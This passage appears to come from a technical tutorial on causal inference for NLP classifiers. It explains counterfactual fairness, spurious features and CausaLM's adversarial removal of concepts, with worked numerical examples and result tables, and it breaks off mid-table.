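Enthusiastic reviewers who write longer and more helpful reviews are a different case. Suppose half of all customers are enthusiastic. Customers also differ in how much they like writing, so 20% would write a long review in any mood, 60% would do so only if enthusiastic, and 20% would always write a short one. Half of all reviews are then long. Readers find 70% of long reviews and 30% of short ones helpful, and nothing else in the text affects their judgment. A model that predicts helpfulness from length alone is right 70% of the time.

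An invariant model cannot use length. For the middle group of customers, a long enthusiastic review and a short unenthusiastic one are two versions of the same text, so they must receive the same score. Long reviews must also receive the same score whether or not they are enthusiastic, because some customers always write long reviews. The same is true of short reviews, because other customers always write short ones. All four kinds of review therefore receive the same score, and the model is right only half the time.

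This loss does not make the model more reliable elsewhere, because readers would value length in any shop. Veitch and colleagues state more generally that an invariant predictor excludes the part of the text tied to both the concept and the label, even when that part is useful in every setting. A shop should not accept the loss if it wants to forecast votes, but it might if it wants to rank reviews without favouring enthusiastic customers.

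### Allowing some paths and forbidding others

Most work on this choice comes from research on fairness, where the concept is a protected attribute such as race or gender. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, apply the strict rule to individuals. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for a person with attribute a and other features x,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

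for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. Here Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the person would have received with attribute a′, which the analyst calculates with the three steps of abduction, action and prediction. Veitch and colleagues treat this as equivalent to counterfactual invariance when Z is a protected attribute.

Hiding a protected attribute from the model does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. In Kusner and colleagues' example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone will overcharge members of that race. If the relationships are linear, a model that receives both race and colour can subtract the part of the colour preference that race explains. The remainder measures aggressiveness,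 which race does not affect.

Counterfactual fairness can forbid even a perfectly accurate prediction. Suppose prejudiced employers refuse to hire members of one group, and people without jobs default on loans more often. Whether someone defaults then depends partly on their group, so a lender that knew exactly who would default could not use that knowledge in its decisions. Kusner and colleagues regard this as a way to avoid repeating past injustice. A lender might reply that unemployment is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan, whatever caused it.

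Kilbertus and colleagues define a resolving variable as one that the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if a chain of arrows leads from the attribute to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. In the Berkeley example, if Department is a resolving variable, the path from Gender through Department to Admission is acceptable, but an arrow straight from Gender to Admission is not. If there are no resolving variables, every chain of arrows from the attribute to the prediction counts as unresolved discrimination.

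Kilbertus and colleagues describe two viewpoints. Under the sceptic's viewpoint, every path from a protected attribute to the model's prediction is a problem until someone justifies it. Under the benevolent viewpoint, a path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy for the attribute, such as a person's name. The choice matters most for paths that nobody has thought about, which are acceptable only under the benevolent viewpoint.

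The benevolent rule requires that P(R | do(P = p)) be the same for every value p of the proxy P, where R is the prediction. A model can meet this requirement and still use features that the proxy affects. Suppose certain names make referees write letters that are 2 points warmer, and a hiring model adds 0.1 to an applicant's score for each point of warmth. If the model also takes the name as an input, it can subtract 0.2 from the scores of applicants with those names. The name then has no overall effect on the score, but differences in warmth unrelated to names still count.

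Path-specific effects let a designer allow or forbid each path separately. Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect of the protected attribute along paths that the designer has forbidden. If a woman applies for a job and her gender is allowed to influence the decision only through her qualifications, the forbidden direct effect compares the employer's decision about her with the decision the employer would have made about a man with her qualifications. In a larger diagram, the variables on forbidden paths respond to the changed attribute, and everything else responds to the original one. The path-specific effect is the resulting average change in the outcome.

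Nabi and Shpitser then look for the probability distribution closest to the data that keeps this effect within chosen limits, which may be zero. In the clinical notes discussed earlier, such a rule could let depression influence the score only through the doctor's recommendation.

*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) describes a simpler method. If the attribute affects one feature fairly and another unfairly, the model receives the first feature unchanged but only the noise term of the second, the variation that the attribute does not explain. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) calculates how much of the accuracy lost under such rules is due to prohibiting each path.

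All of these rules depend on having the right diagram. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the attribute, features, label and prediction can detect unresolved discrimination in general, because two diagrams can produce identical data even though only one contains a forbidden path. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) describes a further difficulty with Nabi and Shpitser's method. New applicants come from the existing world, and there is no obvious way to know what their features would have been in the hypothetical fair one.

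### Subtracting a direct effect

In visual question answering, where a model answers a question about an image, it is possible to block one path without changing the training data. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) presents a diagram in which the question affects the answer both directly and through knowledge that combines the question with the image. The direct path allows a model to reply "yellow" whenever someone asks what colour the bananas are, without using the image. Such shortcuts can work well. In an early dataset, answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was right about 90% of the time.

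Niu and colleagues train three networks together. One receives only the question, one only the image, and one both. A formula combines their outputs into a score S for each possible answer. To make a prediction, they calculate this score twice, once normally and once with a learned constant in place of the outputs of the two networks that use the image. Writing q for the question, v for the image, k for the combined knowledge, and a star for an input that is withheld, the effects are:

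- Total effect: S(q, v, k) − S(q*, v*, k*)
- Direct effect of the question: S(q, v*, k*) − S(q*, v*, k*)
- Difference between them: S(q, v, k) − S(q, v*, k*)

The model chooses the answer for which this difference is largest. Suppose the image shows green bananas, and the full score is 5 for "yellow" and 4 for "green". The question alone gives 4 for "yellow" and 1 for "green". Subtracting leaves 1 for "yellow" and 3 for "green", so the model answers "green".

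Earlier methods also trained a network on the question alone, but discarded it before making predictions. Niu and colleagues object that a question also contains legitimate information, since the words "what color" rule out every answer that is not a colour. They use non-linear formulas to combine the three outputs because, if the outputs were only added, the method's subtraction would cancel the question-only network and rank the answers as if it had been discarded.

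They tested the method on VQA-CP v2, a dataset in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between the training and test data. One version raised an existing model's accuracy from 39.7% to 49.7%. On VQA v2, where the usual answers do not shift, accuracy barely changed, from 63.5% to 63.7%. Most of the improvement on VQA-CP v2 came from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.3% to 74.8%. On questions with answers other than yes, no or a number, including colour questions like the one about the bananas, it fell from 46.1% to 45.2%.

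### Words that matter without deciding the label

Some words affect the label only in combination with other words, so a model should neither ignore them nor rely on them alone. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) contrasts a film's title with the word "not". Replacing "Titanic" with "Ip Man" in a review does not change its sentiment. Removing "not" often reverses the sentiment, but someone who knows only that a review contains "not" cannot tell whether it is positive.

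They describe the difference with two probabilities taken from Pearl's work. The probability of necessity concerns texts that contain the feature and have the label. It is the chance that the label would change if something else that fits the context replaced the feature:

PN = P(Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Y = y)

The probability of sufficiency concerns texts that have neither the feature nor the label. It is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label:

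PS = P(Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, Y ≠ y)

The formulas for necessity and sufficiency apply to a feature in a particular context, and Joshi and colleagues average the results over contexts. "Titanic" scores zero on both, while "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency. Joshi and colleagues call any feature spurious if its sufficiency is below 1, and admit that this may make every feature in language spurious. The useful distinction is between irrelevant spurious features, such as "Titanic", and necessary ones, such as "not".

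The experiments use natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote examples for MNLI, a large dataset for this task, often made a contradiction by negating the first sentence. "Not" therefore predicts contradiction partly because of this habit and partly because of what it means. A model fully invariant to negation would give the same answer for "The differential will grow" and "The differential will not grow", and would often be wrong about one of them.

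Joshi and colleagues estimated necessity by using a language model to replace features in 20 randomly sampled examples, then labelling the results themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between the two sentences, and 0 for a pair of exclamation marks. They are rough because the sample was small, but the difference between word overlap and punctuation is large.

The two kinds of feature need different tests. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something causally unrelated to the label, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should reverse the label. An invariance test is appropriate for a film title, and a sensitivity test is appropriate for the word "not". A model that passes the sensitivity test uses "not", but it may still rely on the word too heavily.

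To detect overreliance, a tester can keep the feature and change the label, but this requires changing other parts of the text too. Joshi and colleagues found that the result depends on which parts change. They trained the language model RoBERTa-large on MNLI and tested it on pairs with high word overlap in which the first sentence does not imply the second. It correctly classified 93.6% of these pairs from MNLI, but only 56.2% of those from HANS, a test set designed to expose reliance on overlap. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passives, so the lower score may partly reflect unfamiliar grammar.

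They also tested two remedies. The first balanced the training data so that the feature no longer predicted the label. They trained models on examples with the feature and tested them on examples without it, and the reverse. For the exclamation marks, which they had added to MNLI, accuracy was similar in both groups. For word overlap, it was very different, even though overlap did not predict the label in training. Models trained on pairs with high overlap did badly on pairs with low overlap, especially when the first sentence implied the second. One explanation is that the two groups require different knowledge. A pair with high overlap may only require knowing that "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same, while a pair with low overlap may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

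The other remedy was to remove the feature from the model's internal representation of the text by repeatedly deleting the directions from which a simple classifier can recover it. Removing the exclamation marks did little harm. Removing word overlap greatly reduced accuracy on pairs with high overlap where the first sentence does not imply the second, because deleting a necessary feature also deletes the combinations of features in which it matters.

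For the same reason, a feature can remain easy to extract after training on balanced data. Joshi and colleagues scored how easily each feature could be extracted, with higher scores meaning easier extraction. The score for word overlap was 3.5 after ordinary training and 3.6 after balancing by removing examples, while the score for the exclamation marks fell from 47.6 to 10.2. This contrast depends on the method, since two other methods that reduce the influence of biased examples changed the exclamation mark score much less, to 42.9 and 48.5. An auditor who finds that a model still encodes word overlap can't conclude that the model misuses it.

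Joshi and colleagues suggested that larger language models might learn the rare combinations better, but did not test this. They also acknowledged that their categories do not show how to train a model on necessary features. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) proposes one approach. It estimates how necessary and how sufficient each feature in a classifier's last layer is, then encourages the classifier to weight features that score high on both more heavily.

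### Whether a single word should be informative

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a specification that needs no causal diagram. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no feature should carry information about the label on its own. P(y | xᵢ) should be the same for every label y, so if there are two labels, half of the reviews containing "amazing" should be positive. A competent reader does not judge a review by that word alone, because it can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. Gardner and colleagues accept that a classifier meant only to sort real reviews can benefit from the correlation between "amazing" and positive reviews, but they want to measure whether a machine understands how people express sentiment.

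People rarely produce data that meets this condition. Gardner and colleagues imagine someone who draws examples from a perfectly balanced source but discards each negative example containing "amazing" with probability r. Of the remaining examples with that word, a fraction 1/(2 − r) are positive, or two thirds if r is 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way makes smaller biases statistically detectable but does not bring the fraction back to a half.

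Gardner and colleagues applied a statistical test to SNLI, another inference dataset, and found that a very large number of its 28,000 distinct words were correlated with a label. A model trained on SNLI had learned some of these correlations. When they gave it only a single word, the average probability it assigned to the associated label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for strongly correlated words than for weakly correlated ones. They caution that a model may treat a word differently in a full sentence.

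*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar to show that this condition and counterfactual invariance are separate requirements. Each sentence names a food, continues with a phrase such as "is" or "isn't", and ends with an adjective. Suppose 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive and 80% of those about sushi are negative. The food is then informative about the sentiment, but replacing one food with the other never changes the sentiment.

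A word can also affect a sentence's sentiment without being informative on its own. Suppose writers negate exactly half of their positive sentences and half of their negative ones. "Delicious" and "isn't" then each appear equally often in positive and negative sentences. Neither word alone helps predict the sentiment, but changing either one reverses it.

Real writers do not negate half of their sentences. If they negate 10% of both positive and negative sentences, positive adjectives will appear in 90% of positive sentences and 10% of negative ones. These adjectives are then highly informative about sentiment, although nobody has introduced a bias. Richer grammars add more conditions like the 50% negation rate, so Eisenstein expects data that meets them all to be vanishingly rare.

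He concludes that a correlation deserves attention when a feature is informative and changing it would leave the true label the same. Deciding whether the label would stay the same requires knowledge of the task. His rule is better for specifying what a model may use, because under Gardner and colleagues' condition, a model's use of "delicious" would be a fault. Their statistical test is still a quick way to find candidate correlations, which a designer can then check one by one.

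Neither Eisenstein's criterion nor Gardner and colleagues' explains why researchers worry much more about models that associate "not" with a label than about models that associate "delicious" with one, because in the toy grammar both words affect the sentiment and both can be informative. Eisenstein suggests that a reason might come from considering many tasks together and preferring each feature to be directly informative for only a few of them.

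### When a new identity term changes the label

Whether a model should use a word can also depend on the sentence. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) studied models that detect toxic comments, meaning comments rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. Their baseline model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% probability. The model should treat these two sentences alike. However, "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differ because people often use "gay", but not "straight", as an insult. Garg and colleagues call such a pair an asymmetric counterfactual.

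The definition allows for this exception. For each comment x, a set Φ(x) contains the versions of x that should receive the same prediction as x, and the model must satisfy |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every x′ in that set, where ε is a small tolerance. The designer leaves a version out of Φ(x) if it forms an asymmetric pair with x, meaning that the two may need different predictions. Which pairs are asymmetric depends on the task and the users' culture, so there is no perfect rule for finding them.

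As a rough rule, Garg and colleagues assumed that asymmetric pairs are less common among comments that people had labelled non-toxic. Most substitutions will leave a harmless comment harmless, but they will also make a comment harmless if it was toxic because it attacked a particular group. The rule has exceptions, such as a harmless comment about "black power" that may become toxic if it refers to "white power" instead.

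One study trained models on 160,000 Wikipedia comments, with a penalty for changing a comment's score when one identity term was swapped for another. On non-toxic comments from a second forum, the average difference in score between versions was 0.140 for the baseline and 0.002 with the strongest penalty. On toxic comments, it fell from 0.241 to 0.004, so the model had also stopped distinguishing between versions that deserve different scores.

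Overall performance hardly changed on the standard measure, but the penalised model made different errors. Among test comments with identity terms, it misclassified 83 toxic comments that the baseline had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual. The penalised model also corrected 20 of the baseline's errors, none of them on comments with an asymmetric counterfactual. Asymmetry therefore accounts for about a third of the new errors.

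Garg and colleagues tried to avoid this harm by applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, but the average difference on toxic comments still fell, to 0.029. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the penalty had made the lists for different identity terms nearly the same. On a scale where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction, their average similarity was 0.25 in the baseline and 0.81 with a strong penalty on non-toxic comments alone. With such similar lists, the model treated the terms alike in every comment, including those where the difference mattered.

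## Adversarial and control tasks chosen from the diagram

Making a model ignore one concept can also make it lose other information it needs, as Garg and colleagues' penalty did. CausaLM, Feder and colleagues' method, is designed to prevent this by adding training tasks that a model can do well only if it keeps that information. The causal diagram determines which tasks to add.

CausaLM changes the encoder, the part of a language model that turns a text into lists of numbers, called its representation. A classifier then computes its score from the representation. The method's inputs are a diagram, a treated concept, one or more control concepts, and texts labelled for all of them. Its output is an altered encoder that should ignore the treated concept and retain the control concepts. An analyst applies it in five steps:

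1. Read the control concepts off the diagram.
2. Write an adversarial task, which requires detecting the treated concept, and a control task for each control concept.
3. Continue training a copy of the encoder on its original tasks and the new ones together.
4. Train one classifier on the original encoder and another on the altered encoder, using the same labelled examples.
5. Run both classifiers on the same test texts and compare their scores.

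The difference in scores is an estimate of how much the treated concept affects the classifier. A designer who wants a classifier that ignores the concept can also use the second classifier.

### Why change the representation and not the text

In 2021, Feder and colleagues rejected the more obvious approach of writing a second version of each text without the concept and running the original classifier on both. Human editors were too expensive for large datasets, and language models could not yet reliably write realistic texts that differed in a single concept. Some concepts are also hard for anyone to edit. Changing the style of a clinical note means rewriting most of it, and replacing long words with short synonyms may change the content too. Deleting every adjective is easy, but it measures the effect of those words, not of the broader concept they partly express.

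They therefore draw a diagram in which the concepts cause the representation directly, and they intervene on the encoder. They describe this as an approximation. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two texts that differ only in whether they contain the treated concept C. The altered encoder, written φᶜ, should satisfy

φᶜ(X₁) = φᶜ(X₂).

An encoder that gave every text the same representation would meet this condition but be useless, so the altered encoder must also represent the other concepts as the original does. The adversarial task is meant to meet the first condition, and the control tasks are meant to preserve the other concepts.

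The practical reasons for avoiding edited texts have since weakened. For *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), paid workers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews to change one aspect at a time, producing a collection of 15,089 texts. For *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote both versions of each text from an explicit structural causal model. Of the explanation methods *LIBERTy* tested, matching, which looks for an existing text that resembles the missing version, performed best overall. An analyst who only wants to measure an effect can now do so without altering the encoder, but a designer who wants to remove an influence may still need to alter it.

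### The training loss

Feder and colleagues used BERT, an encoder with 110 million parameters, which is small by current standards. A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does a task, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. For one treated and one control concept, the loss is

L = L(masked word) + L(next sentence) + L(control) − λ L(adversarial),

where each term is an average over the training examples.

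- **Masked word:** the model predicts words hidden from a text, using the words around them.
- **Next sentence:** the model decides whether one sentence followed another in the original text.
- **Control:** the model predicts the control concept, such as which politician an article is about. Each further control concept adds another term of this kind.
- **Adversarial:** the model predicts the treated concept, such as whether a hidden word is an adjective.

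BERT originally learned from the first two tasks, and continuing to train on them helps it remain a useful general encoder. λ sets the weight of the adversarial task. Feder and colleagues set it to 1 in every experiment without tuning it.

Each task has its own small classifier on top of the shared encoder. All of these classifiers, including the one for the treated concept, learn to make fewer errors. The minus sign applies only to the encoder, which learns to help with the other three tasks and to make the treated concept harder to predict. If the minus sign also applied to the concept classifier, that classifier could raise the loss by giving wrong answers, and the encoder would not have to lose any information.

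### One gradient-reversal update

The concept classifier must be trained to lower its loss, while the encoder must be trained to raise the same loss. Ordinary training moves every quantity in the network against its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that quantity increases. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) reversed this direction for the encoder by placing a gradient reversal layer between it and the classifier. The layer passes numbers forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on its way back.

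In a toy example, the encoder represents a hidden adjective by one number, h = 1. The concept classifier multiplies h by a weight, u = 1, and converts the result into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−uh)).

1. The classifier gives a probability of 0.73 that the word is an adjective. The loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31.
2. The gradient is −0.27 for both u and h, so increasing either one would reduce the loss.
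3. The classifier moves u against its gradient. With a step size of 1, u rises from 1 to 1.27, which makes adjectives easier to detect.
4. With λ = 1, the reversal layer turns the gradient for h from −0.27 into 0.27.
5. The encoder moves against the gradient it receives, so h falls from 1 to 0.73, which makes adjectives harder to detect.

After both changes, the probability is 0.72. It would have risen to 0.78 if only the classifier had changed, and fallen to 0.68 if only the encoder had. A hidden verb that starts at h = −1 moves the other way, to −0.73, so the representations of adjectives and verbs become more alike. (A real encoder changes the weights that produce h, and adds the gradients from its other three tasks before it does so.)

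If the encoder swapped the codes for adjectives and verbs, the classifier's loss would rise only until it learned the swapped codes. Training can settle only when the classifier can't distinguish adjectives from other words. If the two kinds of word are equally common, the classifier can then do no better than assign each a probability of 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69. This is called a saddle point because the loss is at a minimum for one set of parameters and a maximum for the other.

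Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) developed the method in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* for models that learn from one kind of text and must work on another, such as film reviews and book reviews. Their adversarial classifier predicts which kind a text is. Feder and colleagues replaced it with a classifier for the treated concept. In Ganin and colleagues' equations, λ scales both the adversarial classifier's own steps and the reversed gradient. When λ is not 1, this differs from using a layer that multiplies by −λ, which scales only the reversed gradient, so the classifier keeps learning at full speed when λ is small.

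The concept classifier can fail even when the representations still contain the information. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018), the adversary performed at chance during training, yet a classifier trained afterwards on the same representations predicted the writers' demographic attributes substantially better than chance.

### Why the encoder forgets before the classifier learns

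Earlier work often ran gradient reversal while the model was learning its main task, but the two goals can conflict. For example, adjectives help predict sentiment, so training on sentiment pushes information about adjectives back into the encoder while the adversarial task pushes it out.

Feder and colleagues avoid this conflict by altering the encoder first, without using sentiment labels. They then train the task-specific layers that turn the finished representation into a sentiment score. If this second stage also changed the encoder, it could restore the lost information, because nothing would counteract it.

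The order does not remove every conflict. Knowing that a hidden word is an adjective helps a model predict that it is "masterful", so masked-word prediction still works against the adversarial task. Altering the encoder first also means that the main task can't preserve information the classifier will need later, so only the control tasks and the two original tasks can.

### Tasks for four concepts

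Feder and colleagues applied the method to two concepts in product and film reviews and two in short artificial sentences about people's moods.

| Treated concept | Score being explained | Adversarial task | Control task | Diagram behind the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Sentiment | Is the hidden word an adjective? | Name the part of speech of every other word | Adjectives and other parts of speech shape the text |
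| Topic | Sentiment | Is the topic's share of the text above its median? | The same question for a related topic | Both topics shape the text |
| Gender | Mood | Is the person male or female? | Is the name African-American or European? | Gender, race, emotion and place shape the text |
| Race | Mood | Is the name African-American or European? | Is the person male or female? | The same, with gender and race exchanged |

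In each diagram, a dashed line joins the treated and control concepts because they may share a hidden cause. The control concept then lies on the back-door path Treated ← hidden cause → Control → Text → Score, although it is not strictly a confounder. Holding the control concept fixed blocks that path, and the control task is meant to do the same inside the encoder.

The details of a task can decide whether it works. The adjective task hid every adjective and an equal number of other words, so always guessing "adjective" would be right only half the time. The part-of-speech task left out adjectives altogether. Including them under a label such as "none of these" would have taught the encoder to recognise the words it was supposed to forget.

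For topics, they used a statistical model that describes each review as a mixture of 50 topics, each a set of words that tend to occur together. The treated topic for films was the one whose average share in film reviews most exceeded its average share in other reviews. Its top words include "movie", "acting" and "plot". The topic that ranked second on this measure was the control.

For gender, no control task preserved mood, even though mood was a confounder in some versions of the data. In those versions, the experimenters chose people's names to make gender correlate with mood, so mood influenced both the person's gender and the rest of the sentence. Only the encoder's two original tasks could lead it to retain mood.

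### Choosing the control tasks

Feder and colleagues recommend control tasks for potential confounders. The definitions of total and direct effects extend this into a fuller rule:

| Role of the other concept | To estimate the total effect | To estimate the direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | Preserve it | Preserve it |
| Mediator | Do not preserve it | Try to preserve it |
| Another cause of the mediator that also affects the text | Optional | Preserve it |

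The last row covers the clinic where either depression or anxiety led to a recommendation, so the recommendation was a collider as well as a mediator. An encoder meant to isolate the direct effect of depression in this case needs control tasks for both the recommendation and anxiety.

A dashed line between politician and adjectives doesn't show which one influences the other, so the analyst can't apply the rule from the line alone. If politicians influence adjectives, the politician is a confounder and needs a control task. If adjectives influence the choice of politician, as in the reversed version of the worked example, the same control task would remove most of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

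Even with the right control task, a confounder is difficult to preserve because it carries information about the treated concept. In the worked example, knowing which politician an article is about is enough to guess whether it has positive adjectives four times in five, so an encoder that retains the politician cannot make positive adjectives completely unpredictable.

The loss shows how training would resolve this. Suppose every classifier is as good as its information allows, and ignore the masked-word and next-sentence terms. With λ = 1, the remaining loss for four possible encoders is:

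| What the encoder retains | Control loss | Adversarial loss | Control minus adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician and adjectives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Politician only | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Adjectives only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The encoder that retains only the politician, as the rule requires, has the lowest loss any encoder can reach. The concept classifier is still right 80% of the time, so an engineer who expected 50% would wrongly conclude that the encoder had failed to forget the concept. If she then raised λ to 4, retaining only the politician would give a loss of −2.00 and retaining neither would give −2.08, so training would favour an encoder that had also lost the confounder.

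Mediators, such as the doctor's recommendation, raise the same difficulty. To estimate the total effect of depression on a score, an analyst leaves out the control task for the recommendation. Because the recommendation contains information about depression, the adversarial task tends to remove information about both, which is what estimating a total effect requires.

To estimate the direct effect, she adds the control task. The best available encoder then retains the recommendation and only the information about depression that can be inferred from it.

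In two cases, preserving the mediator can't isolate a direct effect at all:

- **The treated concept completely determines the mediator.** Retaining one then means retaining the other. With λ = 1, the control and adversarial losses cancel for every possible encoder, so these two tasks give training no reason to prefer any of them.
- **The mediator alone generates the text.** There is then no direct effect to isolate.

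### TReATE

Feder and colleagues call their measure of a concept's effect the textual representation-based average treatment effect, or TReATE. Write p(x) for the list of class probabilities that a text x receives with the original encoder, and pᶜ(x) for the list it receives with the altered one. The definition is

TReATE = ‖E[p(X)] − E[pᶜ(X)]‖,

where E is an average over texts and the double bars mean adding up the absolute values of the entries. For n test texts, the published estimator is

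(1/n) Σ ‖p(xᵢ) − pᶜ(xᵢ)‖.

The definition averages the probabilities and then measures the difference, whereas the estimator measures the difference for each text and then averages. An example with only two articles shows that the results can differ. The probabilities below are for positive and negative sentiment.

| | Original encoder | Altered encoder | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
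| Article 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Article 2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average of the two articles | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0 |

The definition gives 0 and the estimator gives 0.4. The estimator's result is never smaller than the definition's, because opposite changes cancel in the definition but not in the estimator. The two agree if every text's probabilities change in the same direction. For example, both would give 0.4 if the altered encoder gave article 2 probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8.

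The estimator better suits a designer who wants counterfactual invariance, which is a condition on each text, but it also counts random variation as an effect. The formula for TReATE uses one symbol for the classifier, although Feder and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each encoder. Suppose a concept has no effect, and retraining alone raises half of the positive scores by 0.05 and lowers the other half by 0.05. The definition gives 0, but the estimator gives 0.10 because each change appears in both the positive and the negative probability. To see how much change extra training causes by itself, Feder and colleagues made the same comparison with an encoder that had only continued training on its masked-word task.

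The reference effect used to test TReATE also averages absolute differences over single texts, so the two are comparable. One of the baselines compares texts that contain a concept with texts that do not, but it averages before taking the absolute difference, and it can come out lower for that reason alone.

Because TReATE uses absolute values, it also omits the direction of an effect. A TReATE of 0.4 could mean that the concept makes a positive prediction more likely or less likely. Abraham and colleagues instead average the signed changes in each class's score, which shows which classes' scores rise and which fall.

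### Deleting a concept and switching its value

TReATE compares a representation that contains a concept with one that does not. This suits adjectives, because a text can have none. For gender, the usual question is what would happen if the person were a man instead of a woman.

An invented restaurant review from Abraham and colleagues shows the difference. The original praises the lobster and the decor, complains about a rude waiter, and gives four stars overall. Calling the lobster terrible lowers the rating to two stars, while leaving it out lowers the rating to three, so switching the food from good to bad has twice the effect of deleting it. Calling the waiter friendly raises the rating to five stars, and so does leaving the waiter out.

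The effect of removing a concept from an encoder also depends on how common each value of the concept is. Suppose a classifier gives a sentence a 0.6 probability of expressing anger if it is about a man and 0.4 if it is about a woman. Switching the gender always changes the score by 0.2. A classifier that could not detect gender would give both versions the same score, most naturally the average over the training data. If half of the training sentences are about men, that average is 0.5, and removing gender changes each score by 0.1. If 90% are about men, the average is 0.58, and removing gender changes the score by 0.02 for men and 0.18 for women, or 0.036 on average.

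The classifier responds to gender in the same way in both datasets, but the estimate for one is almost three times the estimate for the other. Feder and colleagues acknowledge the difference between deleting a concept and switching its value as a limitation, although their estimates for gender and race were fairly close to the effects of switching. With real data, an analyst should report how common each value of the concept is, or use edited texts if the question is about switching.

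### When one concept cannot change alone

Topics violate CausaLM's assumption that one concept can change alone, because their shares of a text must add up to 100%. If a film review is 40% about plot and that topic is removed, the other topics must grow from 60% to 100% of the text. Feder and colleagues recognise that topics therefore confound one another. A control task for one related topic limits the problem but does not remove it, and adding a second control topic changed their estimates only slightly.

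The assumption also fails when one concept causes another, unless the analyst wants only the direct effect. Their equations generate all the concepts together from a shared noise term and do not specify how changing one would affect the rest. That information has to come from the arrows between concepts.

Toker and colleagues build the arrows between concepts into their benchmark. They change one concept, recalculate every concept that depends on it while keeping the noise fixed, and have a language model write the resulting text. If education affects work experience in the diagram for a CV, then changing a candidate's education can also change the experience listed. The resulting change in a classifier's score is a total effect. An encoder trained to preserve work experience is meant to estimate the direct effect of education, so its estimate could disagree with this benchmark even if the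 training worked perfectly.

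## Evidence that a model has forgotten one concept and kept another

An engineer can use a causal diagram to choose which tasks to train on, but only experiments can show whether the training worked. Feder and colleagues compared their estimated effects with effects measured on edited texts. They also tried to recover the treated and control concepts from the altered encoder and tested classifiers on data where the treated concept no longer predicted the label.

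### Reviews and templated sentences

The review data combine 8,000 reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances with film reviews from IMDb. The description mentions a sample of 2,000 film reviews, but the training, development and test sets for the adjective experiments total 58,000 texts, which would fit the full set of 50,000 film reviews. To measure the effect of adjectives, a program deleted every adjective from each review, which sometimes breaks the grammar. For example, "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table".

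The Enriched Equity Evaluation Corpus (EEEC), built to study gender and race, has 33,738 sentences made from 42 templates. The main labels are anger, sadness, fear and joy. An earlier corpus had only 11 templates and a median sentence length of six words, so a classifier could have memorised which emotion words go with which label. EEEC's sentences have a median length of 14 words, and some contain ambiguous emotion words. The corpus also has 13 filler sentences, three of which are five times as likely as the others to accompany a given label. Each sentence has one version with the other gender and one with the other race. For example, "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" becomes a sentence about Dan to change the gender and about Nia to change the race.

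Each dataset has balanced, gentle and aggressive versions, which differ in how strongly the treated concept correlates with the label. For adjectives, the gentle version omits the negative reviews with the highest proportion of adjectives, and the aggressive version also omits the positive reviews with the lowest proportion. For gender and race, the experimenters changed how they assigned names to moods. In the aggressive version, the correlation is 0.76 for adjectives, but about 0.24 for gender and race and 0.13 for topics.

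### Estimates against measured effects

The measured effect below is the average change in the original classifier's output when it is given the edited text. The raw comparison is the average output for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. The last column shows results with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a 2020 method without control concepts, in place of the altered encoder.

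| Concept | Version | Measured effect | CausaLM | Raw comparison | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 | Not reported |
| Adjectives | Gentle | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 | Not reported |
| Adjectives | Aggressive | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | Not reported |
| Gender | Balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Gender | Gentle | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
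| Gender | Aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race | Balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
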